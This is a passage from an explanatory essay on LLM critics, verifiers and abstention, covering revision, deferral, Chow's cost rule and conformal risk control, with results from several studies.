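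Deleting refuted claims works best when the claims are separate facts, such as entries in a list. In a proof, deleting one step can invalidate everything after it. Deleting a qualification can also make a true answer false. If an answer recommends a drug and then warns that it is unsafe for children, and the critic wrongly refutes the warning, deleting it leaves a more dangerous answer than the original.

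## What can follow a refutation besides declining

When the critic refutes a right answer and the controller declines, the user gets no answer. The controller could instead return the answer to the proposer for revision, put a question to the user, use a simpler system's answer, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or release the answer with the objection attached. All of these make a false refutation less harmful, because the user may still get a right answer. None of them catches a wrong answer that the critic fails to refute, because the controller takes these steps only after a refutation. They can reduce missed refutations indirectly, because a developer can use a stricter critic when false refutations do less harm. But each one also creates new ways for the system to fail.

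### Sending the answer back for revision

Revision works when the critic is right and the proposer can use the objection. When the critic is wrong, revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as in the problem about circles, where the proposer changed 17 to 7.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects on agents, which are models that work through a task in steps. Their critic was a small language model trained to predict, during a task, whether the agent would fail. It discriminated very well on held-out tasks, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the controller either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or kept the step and added a warning. The controller could interrupt up to three times per task.

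They ran each agent on the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic's interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). This is simple bookkeeping, so it holds for any critic and any kind of correction. An agent that rarely fails offers few failures to recover and many successes to disrupt.

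In one run on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts, the agent Qwen-3-8B got 58 right without the critic. Interruptions recovered 7 of its 42 failures and disrupted 11 of its 58 successes, so the recovery rate r was 17% and the disruption rate d was 19%. At those rates, interrupting helps only an agent that fails more than 53% of the time. Qwen-3-8B failed 42% of the time, so interrupting it lowered its score from 58 to 54.

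The same agent did much worse on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. In a pilot with 50 tasks, it failed 89% of the time without the critic. Interruptions recovered about 12% of the failures (r) and disrupted about 56% of the successes (d). The formula predicted a gain because the failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Per 100 tasks, the interruptions would recover about 11 failures and disrupt about 6 successes.

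The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of its four versions. Each version paired one of the two kinds of interruption with either adjusted or unadjusted confidence scores. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants, such as finding information on the web.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
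| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen's success rate rose by 2.8 points, less than the 4 points that the experiment could reliably detect. The pilot's values of r and d imply a larger gain, about 8 points at the full set's lower success rate, but its d was based on only about five successes per run.

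MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA, which is far too much to be noise. Even if the interruptions recovered nothing, they must have disrupted at least 40% of its successes. Although the controller had no rule for declining, the share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because it kept undoing and retrying steps until it ran out of them.

#### Why an accurate critic did harm

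A critic can interrupt too often even if it has a high area under the curve. In the Qwen run described above, 78 of the 100 tasks had three or more interruptions, although the agent would have failed only 42 if left alone. So it would have succeeded on at least 36 of those 78 without any interruption.

The disruptions all came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked for the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who is in *Scream 2*, and the agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the critic interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

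Changing the critic's threshold did not solve this. At six settings between 0.4 and 0.9, Qwen's success on HotPotQA stayed below the 57% it achieved alone. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, against 51% with the critic at its usual setting. Even a perfect critic that interrupted only failing attempts would have added just 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better attempt would have added 7 to 11 points, but that also assumes perfect judgement. In a small test on tasks where one attempt succeeded and another failed, choosing by the critic's scores gave the successful attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

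Some of the paper's figures conflict. An appendix lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a net gain, yet every version of the critic lowered Qwen's success on both. The paper also claims no version did harm on ALFWorld, but one lowered GLM's success from 14.7% to 13.4%. These conflicts make the pooled values of r and d unreliable, though the large losses appeared in all three runs of MiniMax on HotPotQA.

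The critic was also small, and its warning was only that the action might lead to failure. Adding an explanation written by the agent's own model did not reliably help. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Checking an action before the system takes it

Revision worked better in *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where agents handled simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One component keeps a written record of what the customer wants and what information is missing. Another talks to the customer and proposes actions. The critic, GPT-5.1, reviews only actions that change something, such as cancelling an order or booking a flight. It can approve the action, ask for a revision or abort.

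The table shows averages over six open-weight models, calculated from the reported results. "Right actions" is the share of the changes the system made that were correct.

| Method | Shop: right actions | Shop: tasks completed | Airline: right actions | Airline: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79% | 41% | 81% | 34% |
| Agent that abstains when unsure | 85% | 29% | 88% | 37% |
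| Record and critic, revision only | 82% | 55% | 90% | 45% |
| Record and critic, revision or abort | 88% | 55% | 92% | 44% |

In the shop, abstaining made the agent's actions more reliable, but the agent completed many fewer tasks. Revision raised both reliability and task completion, and adding the option to abort raised the share of right actions further with little loss of completed tasks.

Part of the gain came from the written record rather than the critic. For the four Qwen models, the record alone raised completion in the shop from 41% to 50%, and revision raised it to 55%. In the airline, completion rose from 35% to 39% with the record alone and to 46% with revision. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rewrite the record at the points where it would have asked for a revision, without telling the agent that anything was wrong. Airline completion stayed at 39%, so the explicit objection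 seems to have mattered there.

This critic may have helped, when the one on HotPotQA did harm, because it was a much stronger model, because it reviewed only a minority of turns, or because the agents failed about half of the tasks or more without it, which left more failures to recover. The study does not report r and d, so its results do not show which of these reasons mattered. The critic did not need to be stronger than the agent to help, though. With GPT-5.1 in every role, completion in the shop rose from 61% to 69%, whereas the version of GPT-5.1 that abstained when unsure completed only 25%.

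The critic often aborted too late. In the shop, 94% of the tasks it aborted already contained a wrong action. About a third of the aborts were on tasks that the agent alone completed at least half of the time, so some of them probably stopped work that would have succeeded. With one of the models, changing the critic's instructions from the most lenient to the strictest raised the share of right actions in the shop from 83% to 88% but lowered completion from 51% to 45%.

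### More rounds of revision

Letting the proposer keep revising gives it more chances to fix a mistake, but also more chances to get a bad answer approved. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Abdaljalil and colleagues. They used 2,079 questions about images and long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram or hiding the page that contained the answer.

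In the *sequential* version, a verifier reviews the proposer's answer once and either approves it or abstains. In the *iterative* version, the verifier can also request a revision. This continues for up to three rounds in total, and if the two still disagree then, the system abstains. The table shows the results with GPT-5 in both roles and ordinary instructions.

| System | Image questions: right when answerable | Image questions: declined when unanswerable | Document questions: right when answerable | Document questions: declined when unanswerable |
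|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| Sequential | 53.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Iterative | 59.1% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 48.9% |

On the image questions, revision gained about 16 right answers but lost about 40 correct abstentions. On the documents, it gained about 36 right answers and lost about 141 correct abstentions. Every extra approval of an answer to an unanswerable question is an error, as it is when retrying until something passes.

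Revision did not always make the system more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little between the two versions, and Qwen 2.5 abstained more often on the image questions when it could revise. For most models, though, the best iterative setting was no better than the best sequential one at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

A separate verifier was not always necessary either. With a single prompt to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient, Claude answered 64% of the answerable image questions correctly and declined 63% of the unanswerable ones. The sequential system using Claude answered only 38% correctly but declined 83%. On documents, the two approaches performed about equally well.

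### Asking the user

If the objection is that the question lacks information, the proposer cannot fix it by trying again. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, tested this situation with requests to schedule a meeting, which needed a date, time, duration and list of people. A request might say only "Schedule a meeting with Jack". In one system, a small language model decided whether to ask a question or create the event. In the other, the model judged whether all four items were available, and ordinary code made the decision.

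The model that decided for itself succeeded 75% of the time with two items missing, 60% with three and 10% with four, while the system with the explicit rule always succeeded in all three cases. A third system, which only retried, failed whenever anything was missing. The test was small, with eight scenarios run ten times each.

A system that asks questions can ask for the wrong thing. With another small model, Llama 3 8B, the system correctly identified that only the duration was missing, but then asked what time the meeting should start. Success fell to 75% when one item was missing. Allowing questions only about missing items restored it to 100%.

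A case from Yang and colleagues shows how tiresome such questions can become. A customer exchanged some earbuds for a cheaper pair and was due a refund of $26.48. Without the critic, the agent invented a credit card number, which caused an error. With the critic, the agent asked where to send the refund, but it insisted that a gift card with a $17 balance could not receive $26.48. A refund adds money to the card, so the balance was irrelevant. The customer had to respond to this mistake several times before the exchange went through, and the system submitted the exchange before asking for final confirmation. Yang and colleagues present the case as a success, and it was one compared with inventing a card number.

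Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer. Someone who asks for the number of circles in a triangle can't settle a dispute about the nine-point circle. Sometimes the system can search for the information instead. Sun tested questions whose answers appeared only after further searching. The model ended up with a passage containing the answer 14% of the time when it decided for itself whether to continue, compared with 88% when code decided based on the model's estimate of whether the evidence was sufficient. In 64% of the failures where the model decided for itself, it had noted that the answer was missing but stopped anyway.

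### Using a simpler answer or attaching the objection

A controller can replace a refuted answer with one from a simpler system. The Tribunal gained 3 to 10 points by falling back on a single judge in this way.

The simpler system's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether this will work, because the critic tends to refute answers to harder questions. In Tanveer's count of 100 problems, only 18 of the 59 refuted answers were right, or 31%. A replacement therefore improves on the refuted answers if it is right more than 31% of the time on those same problems. If it is right on half of them, the combined system would answer all 100 problems and get about 64 right and 36 wrong, compared with 34 right and 7 wrong under a strict controller. The fallback adds about 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which is worse than declining if errors are very harmful.

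Releasing the original answer with the objection attached keeps every right answer, but it gives the user the wrong answers that the critic caught. The user then has to judge the dispute. That is reasonable if the objection is specific enough to check, such as an input that crashes a program, but a bare warning gives the user nothing to check. If the proposer is usually right, most warnings may be false, and users might learn to ignore them.

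Vasudev and colleagues tested warnings of a similar form, but gave them to a language model. The warnings lowered Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to about 50%. People may respond differently, and the experiment cannot show how they would respond.

### Passing the question to someone else

With deferral, the cost of declining is the expected loss from whoever decides next. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, use this to compare answering, searching for evidence, deferring and abstaining. Let L_r be the loss from releasing a right answer, L_w the loss from releasing a wrong one, and L_a the expected loss from the fallback. If a share w of a group of answers is wrong, releasing the group costs w·L_w + (1 − w)·L_r per answer. Passing it on is therefore better when

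w > (L_a − L_r)/(L_w − L_r)

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100, a right one carries none, and a reviewer's time adds a loss of 4 per question. If the reviewer gets 5% of the questions wrong, L_a, the expected loss from declining, is 5 + 4 = 9, and the controller should send the reviewer any group in which more than 9% of the answers are wrong. If the questions are hard and the reviewer gets 30% wrong, L_a is 34 and the threshold rises to 34%. The loss from declining therefore depends on the question and on who receives it. The older theory of abstention covers the special case in which L_a is the same for every declined question.

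A developer also needs enough labelled questions to learn which ones to pass on. Jiang and colleagues calculate that halving the margin above the break-even share roughly quadruples the number required. They estimate that a rule for individual questions would need about 1,900 on FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems. Their best such rule had an average loss of 0.755, slightly worse than always taking the same action (0.752). Sorting the problems into a few groups and choosing one action for each group reduced the loss to 0.720. On two larger sets with clearer signals, rules for individual questions did best. The estimates are rough because they use the area under the ROC curve as a stand-in for the share of wrong answers, but they suggest that a developer with a couple of hundred labelled questions should start with a coarse rule.

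#### When the fallback is overloaded or makes the same mistakes

Reviewers have limited time. If the critic refuted 59% of answers, as in Tanveer's count, a service with 1,000 questions a day would send 590 to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 98 hours. Three people working eight hours each could review 144, and the controller would need another rule for the remaining 446. If the reviewers hurried instead, they would make more mistakes, so L_a would rise with the number of questions sent to them.

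A stronger model can handle more questions, but it may make the same mistakes. When the Gemma and larger Qwen judges in the Tribunal study were both wrong, they nearly always gave the same wrong verdict, so passing those claims from one to the other would rarely have exposed the error. A fallback model can also accept a false objection from the critic. The controller could avoid this by asking the fallback model for an independent answer before showing it the objection.

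A critic can make the system look better by deferring every hard question. In the earlier chemistry test, the system released 15 right answers and no wrong ones. Deferral would send the other 78 questions to a reviewer, although 42 of the withheld answers were already right. Suppose the reviewer answers each question afresh and is right 80% of the time. The reviewer would fix about 29 of the 36 wrong answers and spoil about 8 of the 42 right ones, giving the whole system about 77 right answers. The same reviewer working alone on all 93 questions would get about 74 right. The system with the perfect record on released answers would therefore gain about three right answers and leave the reviewer 15 fewer questions.

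## Choosing an operating point when the costs are known

An operator who can put numbers on V, the value of a right answer, and c, the harm of a wrong one, can calculate how strict the system should be. The calculation is simplest when a declined question gets no answer from anyone, because declining then has the same value every time.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. Releasing it gains V with probability p and does harm c with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pV − (1 − p)c. Declining is worth zero. Releasing is therefore better when

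p > c/(c + V)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. If c equals V, the system should release any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If c is 9V, the answer's probability of being right must exceed 90%, and if c is 99V, it must exceed 99%.

Machine learning papers often state the costs as losses instead. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the premises of a mathematics problem before solving it. The paper assigns a fixed loss λ, between 0 and 1, to abstaining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, releasing is better when p is above 1 − λ. Setting λ to V/(c + V) gives Chow's threshold again, so c = 9V corresponds to λ = 0.1.

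The rule works only if p is well calibrated. Suppose c is 9V and the proposer reports 95% confidence in a group of answers, but only 85% of them are right. The rule releases them, and the average loss per answer is 0.15 × 9V − 0.85V = 0.5V.

### Confidence targets and the reward for guessing

Most benchmarks reward guessing, as standard training does, because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. In Chow's terms, this grading sets c to zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

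They argue that developers choose and train models by these scores, so the grading encourages confident guesses. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

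They propose stating a confidence target t and the scoring rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with V = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), which makes c/(c + V) equal to t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3, which the later version uses.) Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

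The stated target does not have to match the real harm of an error, which depends on the application. Stating a target makes the test fair, because a model has no basis for setting its level of caution if the penalty is undisclosed. It also lets the test measure whether a model can adjust how often it abstains, an ability that an operator with particular values of c and V would need.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model alone with a system in which the model answered twice, then acted as critic and judged whether the two answers agreed. The system released the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. With ordinary questions, the critic reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With stated penalties of 1, 3 and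 9, the system with the critic scored higher than the model alone for all four models. It also scored higher with no penalty, but there the critic chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison does not test abstention.

The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the critic, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. They had been instructed to answer only when their confidence was above those levels, so they were overconfident.

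### Where to set the critic's cut-off

A critic's suspicion score is not a probability, but Bayes' theorem connects the two. Let f_R(s) and f_W(s) be the frequencies with which right and wrong answers receive the score s. The odds that an answer with that score is right are

πf_R(s) / ((1 − π)f_W(s))

Chow's rule says to release an answer when these odds are above c/V. Rearranging gives the critic's cut-off. It should refute an answer when

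f_W(s)/f_R(s) > πV / ((1 − π)c)

The left side measures how much more often wrong answers get this score than right ones do. The right side is the minimum ratio at which the critic should refute an answer. It rises with π, so the critic should be more lenient when the proposer is more accurate. With c = 9V, the required ratio is 1 when 90% of the proposer's answers are right and 11 when 99% are.

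The table applies this to the earlier bell-curve model, in which scores centre on 0 for right answers and 2.12 for wrong ones. In every row, c is 9V.

| π | Required ratio | Best cut-off | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 49% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 25% | 7% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.06 | 14% | 14% |
| 99% | 11 | 2.19 | 1% | 53% |

The critic should refute about half of the right answers when the proposer is right half the time, but it should let more than half of the errors through when the proposer is right 99% of the time.

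A developer who improves the proposer but leaves the critic alone can make the system worse. Suppose π rises from 90% to 99% and the cut-off stays at 1.06. Per 1,000 answers, the critic withholds an average of 143 right ones and 8.6 wrong ones. Withholding the right answers loses 143V and withholding the wrong ones prevents 77V of harm, so the system would be better off by 66V without the critic. If the cut-off moves to 2.19, the critic withholds 14 right answers and prevents about 42V of harm, a gain of 28V compared with having no critic.

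This assumes that the scores keep the same distributions when the proposer improves. But the errors that a better proposer still makes may look more convincing. Catching them would require withholding even more right answers, which would further weaken the case for a strict critic.

An operator whose critic gives only a verdict can still compare prompts by their measured errors. In the deliberation study by Sedoc and colleagues, the challenge-first prompt led the system to withhold 18 more right answers and release 11 fewer wrong ones. That prompt was better if c was more than 18/11, or about 1.6, times V.

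### When a critic is worth having

Compared with releasing every answer, a critic loses V on each right answer it refutes and saves c on each wrong one it catches. It is worth having when

παV < (1 − π)(1 − β)c

In the earlier example with α of 10%, β of 20% and 900 right answers out of 1,000, the critic withholds 90 right answers and catches 80 wrong ones. If c equals V, the critic does net harm, because 90 is more than 80. If c is 9V, the critic prevents harm worth 720V and loses 90V in right answers. The expense and delay of running the critic also belong on the left side.

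Applying Chow's rule to the refuted answers as a group gives the same test. An answer that this critic refutes has a 53% chance of being right. That is above the 50% threshold for c = V, so the system should have released those answers, but it is well below the 90% threshold for c = 9V.

A very high c creates a different alternative, which is to decline everything. The critic beats that option only when the right answers it lets through are worth more than the harm from the wrong ones:

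π(1 − α)V > (1 − π)βc

For the critic above, 810V must exceed 20c, so c must be below 40.5V. Together, the two conditions give the range of costs in which a critic is useful. The next table lists that range for three critics from earlier experiments.

| Critic | Right: withheld / released | Wrong: caught / released | Useful when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer's same-model critic, olympiad problems | 18 / 34 | 41 / 7 | 0.4V to 4.9V |
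| Gemini Flash-Lite checking Gemini 3.1 Pro, science questions | 78 / 109 | 8 / 3 | 9.8V to 36V |
| GPT-5.4-mini checking GPT-5.4, chemistry questions | 42 / 15 | 36 / 0 | above 1.2V |

The chemistry critic led the system to decline 84% of questions, but it is still better than no critic once an error does slightly more harm than a right answer does good, because the proposer was so often wrong on those questions. Flash-Lite withheld a much smaller share, but its proposer made few mistakes, so the critic helps only if an error is about ten times as bad as a missed answer. The upper ends of the last two ranges are unreliable because the first of them rests on three released errors and the second on none.

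### Conformal risk control

Operators who can't put a number on c may still be able to name a limit, such as that no more than 2% of questions should receive a wrong answer. *Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing a threshold that respects such a limit. It works with any model and any score, even a badly calibrated one. With 1,000 labelled questions, the steps are as follows:

1. The operator chooses the limit, 2%, before seeing any results.
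2. The operator collects a *calibration set*, here 1,000 questions with known answers, of the kind that users will ask.
3. The system answers every question, and each answer gets a confidence score.
4. For each possible threshold, a program counts the questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. An abstention counts as no error.
5. The program picks the loosest threshold at which (errors + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is at most 2%. In this case, that allows up to 19 errors.

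The extra 1 accounts for the next user's question, which the formula counts as an error because nobody knows yet whether the system will get it wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the other 1,000, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,001. So if at most 20 of the 1,001 are errors, the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 20/1,001, just under 2%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the general result that the expected loss on a new question is at most the chosen limit if each question's loss has an upper bound and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The example meets that condition because a stricter threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, but never the reverse.

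Selective risk does not meet this requirement, because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. If the system releases ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold then withholds five of the right ones, the risk rises from 10% to 20%. A limit of 2% wrong answers across all questions is also looser than the same limit on released answers. At 40% coverage, it allows 5% of the released answers to be wrong.

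Two papers from 2026 address losses that can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof depends on *stability*, meaning roughly that leaving one question out of the calculation does not lead to a riskier threshold. A loss that never rises ensures stability, but a procedure could also be stable for other reasons. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two known repairs. One replaces each question's loss with the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one, which keeps the guarantee but makes the system more cautious. The other adjusts only the average loss, which is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

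*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, points out that the expected error rate is an average over both the new question and the calibration set. An operator has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can lead to a threshold with a true error rate above 2%.

A stronger form of guarantee is that the chosen threshold meets the limit with, for example, 95% confidence. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* uses this form for selective risk. For each threshold, a program counts the released answers and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be 11% after 25 released answers with no errors. Certifying a limit of 10% takes 29 answers with no errors, and certifying a limit of 1% takes 299.

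### A judge with two thresholds

A critic can abstain instead of passing or refuting an answer. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the open-source Python library MAPIE, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hallucination. It labels the answer "not hallucinated" if the score is below a lower threshold and "hallucinated" if it is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, the judge abstains and leaves the answer to a person.

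The example uses questions with one right answer and one false one, such as which of two magazines started first. The judge's scores are simulated, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. The targets are for at least 85% of the "not hallucinated" labels and 80% of the "hallucinated" labels to be right, and for the judge to abstain on at most 20% of answers. All of this should hold with 90% confidence.

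The program tests a grid of threshold pairs on 5% of the data. Three pairs meet every target, and the program picks 0.40 and 0.50, the pair with the fewest abstentions. On the remaining data, 92.3% of the "not hallucinated" labels and 88.0% of the "hallucinated" labels are right, and the judge abstains on 7.7% of answers.

MAPIE compares this with choosing the pair of thresholds that looks best on the calibration data. That method sets both thresholds to 0.40, so the judge never abstains, and 81.6% of its "hallucinated" labels are right, which also meets the 80% target, but only narrowly. In this run, the guarantee made the judge abstain on 7.7% of cases, although the target would have been met without it.

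Half of the answers in the example are false, and the guarantee covers only data with that mix. If the same judge checked a proposer that was right 90% of the time, about 99% of the "not hallucinated" labels would be right, but only 44% of the "hallucinated" ones would be, far below the guaranteed 80%. These figures are calculated from the formulas that generate the simulated scores.

If the costs are known, both thresholds can be calculated. If human review costs h and always correctly determines whether an answer is right, review is the best choice when the probability that the answer is wrong is between h/c and 1 − h/V. With c = 9V and h = 0.3V, the system should release answers with less than a 3.3% chance of being wrong, decline those with more than a 70% chance, and send the rest to the reviewer.

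### Why a risk limit is not a cost

In conformal risk control, the operator chooses the limit. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. That ranking is compatible with almost any limit.

Even an operator who knows the costs can easily choose the wrong operating point by treating Chow's threshold as a limit on selective risk. With c = 9V, Chow's rule releases answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. This differs from a 10% limit on selective risk because Chow's threshold applies to the least certain answer released, while selective risk is an average over all released answers.

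Suppose again that π is 90% and the critic follows the bell-curve model. Releasing every answer gives a selective risk of exactly 10%, so the system could meet the limit without using its critic. But per 1,000 questions, the value of the 900 right answers would only just cancel the harm from the 100 wrong ones. At the best cut-off, selective risk is 1.8% and the system gains about 640V per 1,000 questions. The operator should first calculate the best operating point from the costs, then set a limit of around 2% if a guarantee is also needed.

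### How a limit can leave little to release

A system that declines everything satisfies any limit on errors, so the guarantee does not ensure any minimum coverage. Coverage depends on how often the proposer is right and how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score affects the number of tasks a system declines. For each programming task, the system generates 64 programs and 64 tests, runs them, and groups the programs that produce the same outputs. It abstains if no group is large enough. The paper compares this method with one that uses *perplexity*, a score based on token probabilities. Each method had to keep the average chance that three attempts would all fail at or below 20%, with 90% confidence, counting that chance as zero for declined tasks.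 Both met the limit with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a set of nearly 1,000 short tasks, but the system declined about 30% of tasks with the grouping score and more than 80% with perplexity.

Even the better score led to many unnecessary abstentions. In the main results for that model and dataset, more than half of the declined tasks had at most a 20% chance of three failed attempts, so the model would probably have produced a working program on those tasks.

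The hierarchical study found an even larger gap on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. With a limit of 10% on selective risk, Qwen3-4B released 85% of its answers when the score was the probability of its chosen option, but only 5% when the score came from a probe of its internal activations. Zhang and colleagues, however, had good results with a probe on factual questions, so an operator has to test a score on the task at hand. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, the group-wise method released only about 0.1 to 1.8% of answers, depending on the version. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and got too many of these questions wrong for a 10% limit.

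Long answers have a similar problem if the limit applies to the whole answer. Suppose a controller deletes doubtful claims until at least 90% of the remaining answers contain no errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the controller can keep only two claims per answer, because 0.95² is about 90% and 0.95³ is about 86%. An answer that began with 20 claims would lose 18 of them. If each claim had a 99% chance of being right, the controller could keep ten.

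### Hard questions hidden in an average

The average error rate can meet the limit even when the rate for one group of questions is far above it. Suppose 2% of released answers are wrong on easy questions, 8% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 9.3%, which is within a limit of 10%, but users who ask hard questions get wrong answers at nearly twice the permitted rate. If the mix shifts to half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy, the average rises to 12%, although the system answers each kind of question exactly as before.

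The hierarchical study tested this change in the mix on ARC Challenge. It set one threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a set in which half were hard. It also tested separate thresholds for the three groups. The *hierarchical* method requires all the groups to meet the 10% risk limit at the same time, with 95% confidence. If an answer fails the threshold for its own group, the method checks it against the threshold for a broader group. The table shows how often the risk exceeded the limit in 500 trials, along with coverage when the mix stayed the same.

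| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, hierarchical | Over limit, one threshold, same mix | Over limit, one threshold, harder mix | Over limit, separate thresholds, harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The study defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have produced the failures artificially. But a single threshold still failed in 31 to 39% of trials when the study used another model's confidence, so the original definition alone doesn't explain the failures.

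The single threshold also exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of trials when the mix did not change, about twice the guaranteed maximum of 5%. The program tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold that is too loose will pass by chance. This is a more likely explanation than the small calibration set cited in the paper, because a small set should make this kind of bound more cautious. The test sets were also small enough that the measured risk could exceed 10% by chance when the true risk was lower.

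Whether the loss of coverage is worth accepting depends on the costs, though the paper calls it modest. For Qwen, the hierarchical method reduced selective risk from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% the operator had allowed. Per 100 questions, it withheld about 32 more right answers and prevented about 5 wrong ones, so it is worth using only if c, the cost of a wrong answer, is more than about six times V, the value of a right one.

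### When the questions or the prompt change

The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the calibration set and that the system stays the same. Even a new prompt can break the guarantee. In the hierarchical study, prompting Qwen3-4B to reason step by step while keeping the old threshold raised selective risk to 20.3%, twice the limit. A more formally worded prompt made almost no difference. Recalibrating with the reasoning prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

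A threshold set on a different set of questions can also be too strict. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, Llama released only 29% of its ARC answers, and Qwen and Gemma released none. When the threshold was reset using labelled ARC questions, Llama released 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. An operator moving to a new kind of question should therefore expect to label a few hundred examples.

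Label errors have a similar effect. When 10% of Qwen's calibration labels were flipped at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%. Most confident answers are right, so the flips made about a tenth of them look wrong and used up the whole 10% limit. The paper describes this as desirable because the system errs towards abstaining, but a system that declines more than 90% of questions is close to useless to a user.

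Zhou and colleagues had better results transferring thresholds from one collection of programming tasks to another, and they report no significant decline overall. But when Qwen2.5-Coder used the grouping score to decide which tasks to decline, the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 73% with thresholds set on the same collection to 41% with thresholds from the other.

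## Why no single operating point suits every use

An operator who knows the costs of one use can calculate a setting for it, but most language models serve many uses at once. The essay of May 2026 claims that the right operating point has no abstract value, and gives no proof. An argument for the claim could run as follows:

1. The best setting depends on the value V of a right answer, the harm c of a wrong one, the base rate π and the critic's error rates.
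2. These quantities differ between users, between questions and over time.
3. They differ by enough to move the best setting.
4. So no one setting is best for every use.

Premise 1 follows from Chow's rule, and premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is easy to forget, but the argument fails without it because small differences in cost might barely change the best setting.

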